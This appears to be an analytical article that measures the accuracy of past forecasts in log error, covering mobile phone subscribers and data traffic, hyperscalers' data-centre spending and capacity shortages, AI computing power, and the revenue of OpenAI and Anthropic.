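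Some forecasts were right about what would happen but wrong about when. Mallinson's former research team predicted that location-based services on mobile phones would grow strongly in the mid-2000s, which Mallinson now considers a decade too early. In 2001, according to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, a column that reprints old news, the industry was waiting for a "hockey stick" in wireless data, a sudden upturn in use. Mobile data traffic did not overtake voice until 2009. Measured by log error, a forecast like this would look like a wild overestimate for several years and then, perhaps, an underestimate.

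Predictions about the number of devices per person were also too high. *Wayne Perry* (Windley, 2004) summarises a talk in which Perry, a wireless executive, said that the Japanese operator DoCoMo expected "500% penetration", or five devices per person. Ten years later, developed countries had about 121 mobile subscriptions per 100 inhabitants. Perry also expected that within five years no child would leave the house without a location-aware wireless device.

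### Mobile data

Governments and operators need forecasts of mobile data because each network uses a limited band of radio spectrum, and making more available takes years. In 2005 ITU collected such forecasts from governments and organisations around the world. ITU's *Assessment of the global mobile broadband deployments and forecasts* (2011) compared them with actual traffic. Data traffic in 2010 was more than five times some of the estimates, and by 2011 some operators were carrying more than some of the forecasts for 2020. One forecast had data traffic catching up with voice in 2015, but it did so in 2009.

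ITU had collected a range of forecasts without settling on one, so the fivefold error applies to the lower ones. At least one study, of the European market, was much more aggressive, but ITU could not easily compare it with the others because it used different units.

ITU attributes the underestimate to smartphones, tablets and app stores, which the forecasters of 2005 had not foreseen. In its figures for 2010, smartphones were only 13% of the phones in use, but a typical one generated 79 megabytes of traffic a month, against 3.3 for a basic phone. The average across all phones was therefore about 13 megabytes, four times what it would have been if every phone had been basic. A forecast that left out smartphones would have had a log error of +2.0 even if it had correctly predicted the number of users and how much each would use a basic phone.

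Forecasts made after this surprise erred in both directions. In January 2011 the UMTS Forum, an industry association for third-generation mobile networks, forecast 127 exabytes of mobile traffic in 2020 and 350 exabytes in 2025. Both are annual totals, while most other forecasts are monthly. The Forum described 127 exabytes as 33 times the traffic of 2010, which implies 3.8 exabytes for 2010, or 0.32 a month. That is close to ITU's later figure of 0.26 a month for data, which confirms that the Forum's totals are annual.

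The Forum's forecast for 2025 was 350 exabytes a year, or 29 a month. Ericsson (2026), which measures traffic on operators' networks, puts the total at the end of 2025 at 146 exabytes a month, or 203 with fixed wireless access, which is home broadband delivered over a mobile network. Traffic was therefore five to seven times the forecast. Traffic at the end of the year was about a tenth above the 2025 average, which changes the log error by only 0.1. The Forum's model was designed to run only to 2020, and ITU printed the 2025 figure as a rough indication.

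Cisco's forecasts were too high at about the same time. In 2012 Cisco expected mobile data traffic to reach 2.4 exabytes a month in 2013 and 10.8 in 2016. A year later it cut these figures to 1.6 and 7.4. The telecoms blog Disruptive Wireless welcomed the cut but thought the new figures were still too high. Cisco explained in a reply on the blog that people were using laptops on mobile networks less than it had expected, that data caps were limiting traffic and that Europe's economy was weak. Traffic was about 1.6 exabytes a month in 2013 and about 7 in 2016. The revised forecast was nearly right, but the original was about 50% too high for both years.

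Cisco had also removed the 2012 edition from its website. It said that it always posted only the latest forecast, but the blog pointed out that the edition before the 2012 one was still there. Removing old forecasts makes a forecaster's accuracy hard to check, and the blog had to link to a copy of the 2012 edition on another site.

Ericsson made a similar mistake about laptops and has been more open about it. In 2021 it reviewed ten years of its own forecasts. The early editions had overestimated 4G laptops and tablets, because people connected those devices through their phones, and had underestimated smartphones and the traffic they would generate. Ericsson's November 2015 forecast for 2021 was right about the number of smartphone subscriptions but too low on traffic. It was too high on total mobile subscriptions, partly because it was unclear how many people would want two SIM cards. It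 also underestimated 5G adoption, because the industry agreed in 2017 to finish the standard sooner than planned.

Ericsson attributes much of the unexpected growth in traffic to a few events in large countries. In 2015 an American operator stopped counting popular video services against its customers' data limits, and its competitors soon copied it. In 2017 a new operator in India started selling 4G very cheaply. In 2018 Chinese operators began competing on price, and worldwide traffic grew about 90% in a year, from a level already three to four times that of 2015. These events resemble those behind Kelly's double peak 25 years earlier. Ericsson concludes that once a mobile standard is global and reaches about 40% of the world's population, adoption can outpace even the most optimistic forecasts.

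A later Ericsson forecast, from June 2017, had traffic growing 42% a year from 2016 to 2022. Mallinson writes that the actual percentage was "around 12% higher" and that this compounds to a doubling over six years. If this means 12 percentage points, traffic grew 54% a year and ended up at 1.6 times the forecast, a log error of +0.7. To get a doubling, the factor by which traffic multiplied each year must have been 12% larger than forecast, which means growth of 59% a year and a log error of +1.0. Mallinson suspects that Ericsson may prefer to be conservative in public, since a bigger market would attract competitors.

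### Two long forecasts of traffic in 2025

In May 2011 Mallinson predicted that mobile data traffic would grow a thousandfold between 2010 and 2025. The forecast was based on falling costs, not on guesses about which applications people would use. In fibre optics, the cost of carrying a given amount of data had halved about every 18 months in the late 1990s, and Mallinson expected the same in mobile networks. Mallinson also expected competition to make operators pass on the savings, and demand to grow as a result. Traffic that doubles every 18 months grows 58% a year, or about a thousandfold in 15 years.

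The prediction was close, but how close depends on the estimate of traffic in 2010. ITU's *IMT traffic estimates for the years 2020 to 2030* (2015) puts it at 256 petabytes a month (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte), so a thousandfold increase would be 256 exabytes. Ericsson's figure of 203 exabytes for the end of 2025 is a fifth lower, a log error of −0.3. But another table in the ITU report gives a total of 237 petabytes for 2010, and Mallinson used Ericsson's figure for that year. If the true base was about 200 petabytes, the prediction was almost exactly right. Without fixed wireless access, which was tiny in 2011, traffic reached only 146 exabytes, a log error of −0.8 against the 256 exabytes.

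Mallinson attributes the accuracy to a broad view of networks, devices and applications, but adds that probable overestimates of some factors, such as the number of new cell sites, offset underestimates of others, such as the supply of new spectrum. Extrapolating the same trend was less accurate afterwards. In 2023 Mallinson expected growth to stay at least around 40%, thought it more likely to return towards 58% than to fall much further, and called Ericsson's forecast of 26% a year from 2022 to 2028 "much too low". Growth in the year to the first quarter of 2026 was 22%.

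The other long forecast shows the risk of fitting a curve to past growth. ITU's 2015 report contains an estimate from China that mobile traffic would reach 543 exabytes a month in 2025, or 607 including traffic between machines. The forecasters fitted a curve to the yearly growth rates from 2005 to 2012, extended it to 2030 and compounded the resulting rates. Traffic had grown more than fourfold in the first of those years and 48% in the last, but the curve implied growth of about 54% a year throughout the 2020s.

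The estimate of 543 exabytes a month for 2025 was 3.7 times Ericsson's figure of 146, or 2.7 times the total of 203 with fixed wireless access. The 3.7-fold error came from two assumptions. The estimate assumed 13.8 billion subscriptions, but Ericsson counts about 8.8 billion (a log error of −0.65). It also assumed 39.4 gigabytes a month per subscription, but Ericsson's figures imply about 16.6 (−1.25). The log errors add up to −1.9. The forecast is not absurd as a growth rate. It implied that traffic would grow 64% a year from 2012, while traffic actually grew 48% (52% with fixed wireless access), and the difference compounded over 13 years.

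The same curve has traffic at 4,394 exabytes a month in 2030. Ericsson now expects 515 for 2031, including fixed wireless access.

The Finnish equipment maker Nokia gave ITU an estimate that handled the slowdown differently. It assumed that the number of subscriptions would grow 5% a year from 2010 to 2030 (2.65-fold), that the share with broadband would rise tenfold along an S-curve and stop at 100%, and that traffic per subscription would grow 25% a year (87-fold). Multiplied together, these give about 2,300-fold growth. Starting from ITU's 256 petabytes, that is about 590 exabytes a month in 2030, while Ericsson now forecasts roughly 450. Nokia's higher scenario, which included machines, came to 14,000-fold and now looks far too high. It was six times as large because it assumed that subscriptions would grow 15% a year instead of 5%.

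### The forecasts on one scale

The table below shows the forecasts that have both a number and a known outcome. Traffic is in exabytes per month. Years are counted from the last actual figure the forecast was based on or, if there was none, from the date of the forecast. The last column is the log error divided by the number of years.

| Forecaster and date | What and when | Forecast | Outcome | Years | Log error | Per year |
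|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, about 1980 | US subscribers, 2000 | 0.9 million | 109 million | 20 | +6.9 | +0.35 |
| Porter, 1984 | US subscribers, 2000 | 2 million | 109 million | 17 | +5.8 | +0.34 |
| BIS, 1991–92 | European GSM subscribers, 1995 | 1.9 million | over 7 million | 4 | +1.9 | +0.47 |
| Economic Services, 1991–92 | World subscriber growth, 1991–95 | 1.7-fold | 4.9-fold | 4 | +1.5 | +0.37 |
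| Motorola, about 1991 | World subscribers, 2000 | 100 million | 725 million | 9 | +2.9 | +0.32 |
| Motorola, 1995 | World subscribers, 2000 | 200 million | 725 million | 6 | +1.9 | +0.31 |
| MTA-EMCI, 1995 | World subscribers, 2000 | 246 million | 725 million | 6 | +1.6 | +0.26 |
| ITU, 1995 | World subscribers, 2000 | 260 million | 725 million | 6 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| AT&T, 1995 | World subscribers, 2000 | 300 million | 725 million | 6 | +1.3 | +0.21 |
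| Ericsson, 1995 | World subscribers, 2000 | 350 million | 725 million | 6 | +1.1 | +0.18 |
| Lower estimates sent to ITU, 2005 | Data traffic, 2010 | – | over 5 times the forecast | 5 | over +2.3 | over +0.46 |
| UMTS Forum, 2011 | Traffic, 2025 | 29 | 146 to 203 | 15 | +2.3 to +2.8 | +0.15 to +0.19 |
| Mallinson, 2011 | Traffic, 2025 | 256 | 203 | 15 | −0.3 | −0.02 |
| Cisco, 2012 | Traffic, 2013 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
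| Cisco, 2012 | Traffic, 2016 | 10.8 | 7 | 5 | −0.6 | −0.13 |
| Cisco, 2013 | Traffic, 2016 | 7.4 | 7 | 4 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Chinese estimate for ITU, 2015 | Traffic, 2025 | 543 | 146 to 203 | 13 | −1.9 to −1.4 | −0.15 to −0.11 |
| The same, with machines | Traffic, 2025 | 607 | 203 | 13 | −1.6 | −0.12 |
| Ericsson, 2017 | Traffic growth, 2016–22 | 8-fold | 13- to 16-fold | 6 | +0.7 to +1.0 | +0.12 to +0.16 |

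The 900,000 forecast was wrong by a factor of 120, but its error per year was about the same as that of Motorola's 1991 forecast or the 15% growth that Economic Services expected. Its total error was so large because it looked 20 years ahead. Motorola and Economic Services would also have been off by a factor of about a hundred if they had made 20-year forecasts with the same yearly error.

Cisco's forecast for 2013, by contrast, had a fairly small total error but a large annual one. It was off by 50% over two years, or −0.30 a year, nearly as large as Motorola's annual error in the other direction. Because Cisco publishes a forecast every year, it was able to notice and correct the error after one year, which the person behind AT&T's figure apparently did not do.

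All ten subscriber forecasts in the table were too low, but Kelly chose some of them to show how wrong the industry had been, and nobody seems to have compiled a similar table for telepoint or DECT. The traffic forecasts are more evenly divided between too high and too low.

### Traffic since 2025

Ericsson's recent forecasts have been slightly too low. Traffic including fixed wireless access reached 210 exabytes a month in the first quarter of 2026, up 22% in a year, which Ericsson describes as above expectations. The increase came mainly from strong growth in India and North America. Ericsson also raised its forecast for 2031 slightly, to 515 exabytes a month, with growth averaging 17% a year and slowing to 14% by 2031. In the same edition it lowered its forecast for standalone 5G, the newest kind of 5G network, because operators in Latin America, Europe and the Middle East were adopting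 it more slowly than expected.

The forecast assumes that people will not start using augmented- and virtual-reality devices in large numbers until near the end of the period. According to Ericsson's *Mobile data traffic outlook*, faster adoption could push traffic well above the forecast, and generative AI applications, tariffs and the spread of home broadband over mobile networks could also affect traffic. If growth stayed at 22% a year, traffic would reach about 670 exabytes a month in 2031, and Ericsson's forecast would have a log error of +0.4.

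## Forecasts of cloud and data-centre growth

Cloud companies have underestimated their own spending on data centres, even though they decide how much to spend. Mobile operators, by contrast, had to guess what millions of customers would do. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the Internet. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell it, while Meta builds data centres for its own services. These five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

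News reports often mix up three figures for a company's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). Wall Street analysts forecast it, and reporters usually quote the average of those forecasts. The company then issues guidance on what it expects to spend that year, and after the year ends it reports what it spent. Only the guidance is an insider's forecast, and it is partly a plan, because the company is describing its own budget.

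Alphabet, Google's parent company, had higher capital expenditure in 2025 than either analysts or the company itself first forecast. Analysts expected $58.7 billion, as S&P Global (2025) reports, and the company's first guidance was $75 billion. Alphabet raised its guidance to $85 billion by July and to $91–93 billion by October, according to Fortune (2025). It spent $91.5 billion. The base-2 log error was +0.64 for the analysts and +0.29 for the first guidance.

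### Capital expenditure

Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who writes the blog Platformonomics, has totalled the companies' capital spending every year for a decade. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* counts finance leases, which let a company pay for servers over their useful life. These leases made up about a quarter of Microsoft's $118 billion in 2025, and many published totals leave them out. Fitzgerald's totals include Amazon's warehouses and trucks but not the computing capacity that companies rent from others, which counts as a running cost. The amount left out is growing. Meta's future lease obligations for AI data centres rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

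Estimates of planned spending also depend on which companies are counted. On 6 February 2026 Angelo (2026) put the year's total at more than $630 billion, while Invezz's *Inside Big Tech's $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026), which included Oracle, put it at more than $700 billion.

The table uses Fitzgerald's totals for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that analysts' average forecast implied growth of roughly 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025. The first two analyst forecasts in the table apply that rate to the previous year's spending. The company guidance figures exclude Microsoft, which gives no calendar-year guidance. The outcomes for 2026 are the midpoints of the companies' October guidance, taken from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

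| Forecast | For | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, start of 2024 | 2024 | 186 | 251 | +0.43 |
| Amazon's own guidance, October 2024 | 2024 | 75 | 84 | +0.16 |
| Analysts, start of 2025 | 2025 | 301 | 416 | +0.47 |
| Guidance from Amazon, Google and Meta, early 2025 | 2025 | 243 | 298 | +0.30 |
| Growth of 2024 repeated | 2025 | 407 | 416 | +0.03 |
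| Analysts, December 2025 | 2026 | 527 | 730 | +0.47 |
| Guidance from Amazon, Google and Meta, early 2026 | 2026 | 505 | 560 | +0.15 |
| Growth of 2025 repeated | 2026 | 691 | 730 | +0.08 |

The analysts made nearly the same mistake three years running. Spending grew 62% in 2024, and they then forecast 20% for 2025. In December 2025 they expected growth to slow from 75% in the third quarter to 49% in the fourth and to 25% by the end of 2026. It was 65% in the fourth quarter, by the count of Platformonomics (2026), and 84% in the third quarter of 2026. (The 2026 error is probably a little smaller than the table suggests, perhaps +0.4, because Goldman Sachs seems to count spending more narrowly than Fitzgerald does.)

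Assuming that spending would grow at the previous year's rate would have given better forecasts for 2025 and 2026 than those of the analysts or the companies. This method would have failed for 2024, because Amazon's spending had fallen for two years and Meta's had fallen in 2023. As with Internet traffic, extrapolation failed when the growth rate changed.

Goldman Sachs came close with a different method, comparing AI spending with earlier investment booms as a share of the economy. In December 2025 its analysts calculated that spending would have to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. On that basis they suggested that it could exceed the average forecast by as much as $200 billion, for a total of $727 billion. They meant this as an upper limit, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reports that by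 the first-quarter results of 2026 the companies planned to spend about that much.

The companies forecast more accurately than the analysts, but they had more information and controlled the budget. Amazon's guidance of October 2024 was therefore a surprising miss. With less than three months of the year left, the company expected to spend $75 billion in 2024 but spent 12% more, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025).

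Higher spending doesn't always mean more capacity. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of the company's 2026 budget to rising prices for memory chips. A forecaster could have predicted the number of servers correctly and still underestimated their cost. Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean weaker demand either. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected spending by $5 billion because suppliers were delivering capacity late.

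The combined guidance has barely moved since spring 2026, unlike the year before. To meet its guidance, Google would have to spend at least $63 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51 billion in the third, and Meta at least $49 billion, up from $35 billion. One or both could therefore fall short. Cash may also start to limit spending. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought that a shortage of supplies or willing investors was more likely to do so than the companies' cash flow. By the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Google and Meta were spending more on capital investment than the cash their operations brought in.

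Even so, these four companies have said they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be growth of 37%, about half the rate of 2026. Amazon has also told investors it believes that revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

### When the shortage would end

Microsoft has repeatedly told investors how long it expected to be short of capacity. In April 2024 Hood said that AI demand was "a bit higher than our available capacity", Nordot reported. In July the company expected the shortage to last at least until the end of the year, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft's big problem*. That autumn Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was confident that supply and demand would start to match later in the financial year ending in June 2025, according to ITPro's *Data center constraints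 pinch as Microsoft reports soaring AI demand*.

Microsoft's shortage of data-centre capacity has lasted longer than the company forecast. In January 2025 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had been "short power and space", according to CFO Dive. In April Microsoft expected the shortage to continue through the quarter ending in June, as Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q3 revenue growth checks in at 33%* (2025) reports. In October Hood said it would last until at least June 2026, a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft CEO speaks of global cloud factory as Azure stalls*. A month after that date, Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, concluded that customers should expect shortages for the foreseeable future.

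Every statement that gave a date put the end of the shortage no more than about eight months away, yet the shortage has lasted for over two years. Hood usually said "at least", so those statements were not strictly wrong, but anyone who read them as forecasts would have been too optimistic every time. Nadella's statement was more definite and was wrong by more than a year.

Microsoft may have made the shortage worse by cutting back in the belief that it would end. In late 2024 it slowed the construction of data centres, gave up leases for gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. According to Fitzgerald, it reversed that guidance a quarter later. The timing fits Nadella's optimism that autumn, but Microsoft was also renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI and may have expected to need less capacity for it.

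A company can't quickly correct an underestimate of this kind. It needs land, permits and a connection to the power grid before it can install chips, so much of the capacity available in 2024 came from decisions made years earlier. Google treated the launch of ChatGPT as an emergency, but took more than a year to noticeably speed up its data-centre construction.

Poor forecasting explains only part of the shortage, because how Microsoft divides its existing machines also affects how long customers of Azure, its cloud service, must wait. Hood said in October 2025 that the company balances Azure's growth against the needs of its own applications and research. Nadella said that it turns down some demand it could serve because serving it is not in the company's long-term interest, according to Yahoo Finance's *Microsoft beats estimates as Azure growth hits 40%* (2025).

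Alphabet, like Microsoft, could not keep up with cloud demand in early 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Alphabet, Microsoft can't keep up with cloud demand*. A year later, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which a planning mistake at one company would not explain.

### The early cloud market

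Forecasts of the cloud market in its early years appear to have been much more accurate. In 2009 the research firm Gartner, an outsider, forecast that worldwide cloud revenue would grow from $56.3 billion that year to $150.1 billion in 2013, as Channel Insider reported. Early in 2013 Gartner estimated that year's revenue at $131 billion, according to APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion*. The forecast was therefore too high, with a log error of −0.20, or −0.05 a year. Gartner (2010) lowered the outlook to $148.8 billion in 2014. At a constant growth rate, that implies about $122 billion for 2013, which was slightly too low (+0.10).

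However, most of this market was not what people now call cloud computing. Computerworld reports that $46.6 billion of the 2009 total, or 83%, came from business processes, a category in which Gartner included online advertising, e-commerce and payments. Google's search advertising revenue therefore counted as cloud revenue. Renting out servers and storage, the business AWS is known for, was growing 42% a year but brought in only $6.1 billion of the $111 billion total in 2012. A forecaster could have been wrong about it by a factor of two and hardly changed the total. Fast-growing data traffic was once hidden in the same way by the much larger volume of telephone calls.

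Gartner (2009) expected revenue from business applications delivered over the Internet to grow from $7.5 billion in 2009 to just over $14 billion in 2013, about 17% a year. At that rate, revenue would have reached $22 billion in 2016. Gartner's final count for 2016 was $48.2 billion, more than twice as much, though it may cover more kinds of software.

Gartner underestimated online software even over a single year. In January, Gartner (2016) forecast $37.7 billion for online software that year, a log error of +0.35. Its forecast for the whole cloud market, $204 billion, was much closer to the eventual $219.6 billion (+0.11). Online software accounted for two thirds of the shortfall in the whole-market forecast, and Gartner (2017) acknowledged that the software figure was "far greater" than it had expected.

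Later forecasts are harder to score because Gartner's series changed. In October 2017 Gartner projected cloud revenue of $260.2 billion for that year. Eighteen months later, Gartner (2019) put 2018 revenue at $182.4 billion and forecast 17.5% growth for 2019. The market had not shrunk by 30%, so Gartner must have started counting a narrower set of services. Anyone who scored the older forecasts against the newer figures would wrongly conclude that they were large overestimates.

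Smaller revisions can also mislead. Gartner (2019) forecast in November that revenue would grow 17% in 2020, to $266.4 billion. The following July, during the pandemic, Gartner (2020) cut expected growth to 6.3%, but its dollar forecast fell only 3%, to $257.9 billion, because it had meanwhile raised its figure for 2019 from $227.8 billion to $242.7 billion.

### Electricity and computing power

Data centres' electricity use will probably grow much more slowly than the computing they do. James (2026), in *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030*, writes that it may reach about 945 terawatt-hours a year by then, which is close to Japan's total electricity use today. If the doubling is counted from 2025, it means growth of about 15% a year. Goldman Sachs expects data centres' power demand to rise 165% between 2023 and 2030, which is also about 15% a year.

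The two forecasts agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right, since the Wall Street analysts also agreed on roughly 20% growth in capital expenditure. If power demand grew 20% a year instead of 15%, it would reach about 3.6 times its 2023 level in 2030. Goldman Sachs forecasts 2.65 times, so the log error would be +0.4.

Computing power can grow much faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's estimates show this for two generations of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. The H100 uses 700 watts and the older A100 uses 400, but the H100 does about three times as much computing, so the same work takes 45% less power. Because the H100 costs only about twice as much, the same work also costs a third less. Growth in capital expenditure therefore understates growth in computing power.

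In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate how much computing power AI chip makers add each quarter. These additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so their doubling time rose from under five months to nine.

According to Epoch AI's chip data, Nvidia and Google supplied about 3.14 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, and the average chip was about 1.87 times as powerful. Together, these increases raised the new computing power supplied about 5.9-fold. The H100's share of it rose from 36% to 79%. Part of the surge was therefore a one-time switch to a better chip, which came when ChatGPT had set off a rush to buy.

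Quarterly additions of computing power grew sixfold in 2023. Extrapolating that rate implied a 36-fold increase over the next two years, but the actual increase was about sixfold, a log error of −2.5. Internet traffic had slowed in the same way after its surge of 1995 and 1996. Forecasts made in early 2024 could therefore be far too high for computing power if they extrapolated past growth, and too low for spending if they assumed a slowdown.

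The sixfold and 2.5-fold growth rates are for new supply, not for all the computing power in use. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The more recent figure in its *Data Insights* is 2.6-fold in a year. The same chips' capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold, because the newer chips suit that work especially well. A forecast of how many agents the world could run, based on growth in total computing power, would have been too low by almost a factor of two after one year.

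Even 4.6-fold growth may not be enough to end the shortages. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated worldwide capacity for running AI models and found that demand for tokens, the units of text suppliers use to measure usage, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Growth in new computing power may have slowed further in 2026, but Juniewicz and You found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no sales of it by July.

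## Forecasts of AI use and revenue

The AI laboratories that rent much of this computing power have also underestimated demand for their products. The best-known case is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

### ChatGPT's launch

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the chatbot had a million users within five days, according to an article that the software developer Willison (2023) quotes. That is a log error of at least +3.3. Business Insider reports that the day before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes".

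These were casual guesses, and the account of the betting pool comes from a single employee. But other staff also remember being surprised, and Willison (2025) quotes two of them. John Schulman expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Sandhini Agarwal said that people who constantly work on the models forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. If Agarwal is right, being an insider made this forecast worse.

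Outsiders, by contrast, may have overestimated ChatGPT's user numbers in its first two months. The figure of 100 million users, which people still repeat, came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison points out in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that two people who knew the actual figures put the number at more than 30 million. ChatGPT had 800 million users by November 2025, so its user numbers doubled about every 7 months if they started from 30 million, but only every 11 months if they started from 100 million.

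### Run rate and yearly revenue

Most published figures for AI companies' sales are run rates, usually the past month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo). But companies can also annualize revenue from a quarter or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own run rate (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026).

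When a company is growing quickly, its run rate at the end of a year is far higher than its revenue for that year. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), but its revenue for 2025 was just under $4.6 billion, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). A forecast of $4.6 billion for the year would have been accurate, but would seem too low by half if a journalist compared it with the run rate.

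The Decoder compared a run rate with a year's revenue when it wrote that OpenAI's expected run rate of $20 billion for the end of 2025 was more than four times Anthropic's most optimistic revenue forecast for that year. OpenAI's run rate was only a little over twice Anthropic's.

Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. When a cloud company resells a model, the laboratory can count everything the customer pays (gross revenue) or only what it keeps after the partner takes its share (net revenue). In August 2026, news reports put OpenAI's run rate at $68 billion. In October, the company told investors that its run rate was approaching $50 billion. A source cited in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) said that the first figure was gross, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, and the second was net. Technology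 shares fell on the news, although most of the gap came from the change of definition. A forecaster who correctly predicted $68 billion in gross revenue would have had a log error of −0.4 against the net figure.

### OpenAI's forecasts up to 2025

Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022) reported in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (also carried by the news site Rappler) that OpenAI had been telling investors it expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024. This was already a bold forecast, since OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was $28 million, according to Fortune (2023), and reaching $1 billion would take 36-fold growth in two years.

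The forecast was still much too low. By August 2023 OpenAI was making about $80 million a month. At that rate, the last five months of 2023 would have brought in $400 million, twice the forecast for the whole year. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reports that in September 2024 OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion for that year. The log error for 2024 is +1.9, or +0.9 a year, nearly three times the yearly error in Motorola's 1991 forecast of mobile subscribers. OpenAI may have prepared the investor pitch before it knew how popular ChatGPT would be, and it was not yet charging for ChatGPT.

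A year later, insiders were too cautious again. They thought OpenAI could double its revenue from a run rate of $2 billion in December 2023 to $4 billion in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Aims To Earn $4 Billion In Sales In 2025*. Its revenue for 2025 was probably about three times that. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026. Subtracting Anthropic's $1 billion and $9 billion leaves $5.5 billion and $21 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI's run rate grew at a constant percentage rate, its revenue for the year was (21 − 5.5) / ln(21 / 5.5), or about $12 billion.

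The estimate is rough. The same calculation gives $3.6 billion for Anthropic, below the actual $4.6 billion because much of the company's growth came early in the year. OpenAI may therefore have reached its goal of $13 billion for 2025, which The Information, a technology news site, called "more than reasonable" in mid-2025. OpenAI's forecast of a $20 billion run rate by the end of 2025 was also close to the outcome. These later forecasts were made only a few months to a year ahead, so they had less time to go wrong.

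### Anthropic's forecasts

In early 2025 Anthropic gave investors two revenue forecasts. The base case, which it considered most likely, was $2.2 billion in 2025 and $12 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025). The optimistic case was up to $3.7 billion in 2025, according to Victor and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Projects Soaring Growth to $34.5 Billion in 2027 Revenue*, and $34.5 billion in 2027.

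Anthropic's revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 was double the base case (+1.1) and about a quarter more than the optimistic case (+0.3). Revenue grew 12-fold in a year, while the optimistic case had assumed less than tenfold growth. The result was above the forecast's whole range, which is a more serious forecasting error than missing the base case.

Anthropic's revenue has overtaken the forecasts for 2027 even faster. Anthropic made $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the base case for all of 2027, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). It told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which brings the first nine months of 2026 to about $33 billion, almost the optimistic figure for 2027. *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* (Muppidi) reports that Anthropic raised its optimistic forecasts in the summer of 2025 by only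 13–28%, to $70 billion for 2028. Four quarters at the third-quarter 2026 level would bring in $67 billion, close to that 2028 forecast.

At the start of 2026, Anthropic expected its revenue to grow about fourfold that year, according to gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026), a blog post that summarises Epoch AI's research. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, or 11 times the 2025 figure, and the forecast's log error will be +1.4.

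Extrapolating past growth would have produced better forecasts, but they would still have been far too low. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's run rate had grown tenfold a year since it reached $1 billion, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025. Its statistical test moderately favoured the view that growth had slowed. From $9 billion at the end of 2025, sevenfold annual growth would have led to about $20 billion by the end of May 2026, and tenfold to about $23 billion. The actual run rate was $47 billion. Growth had slowed and then sped up again, as it did for mobile phones after 1992, so a forecaster who gave the recent slowdown more weight would have done worse.

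### Planning for tenfold growth

Anthropic had planned for growth of up to tenfold a year when its revenue began growing at an 80-fold annual rate in early 2026. The tenfold figure may still prove nearly right for 2026 as a whole, since revenue is on course to grow about 11-fold (+0.1). But Anthropic ran short of computing power because so much of the growth came early. At a steady tenfold a year, its run rate would have multiplied by 2.6 by the end of May. It had multiplied by 5.2, so capacity planned for tenfold growth would have met half the demand.

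A planner therefore needs to forecast both the amount and the timing of growth correctly. Anthropic also couldn't plan for the highest possible growth, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the company would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing capacity for tenfold growth and got fivefold growth (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

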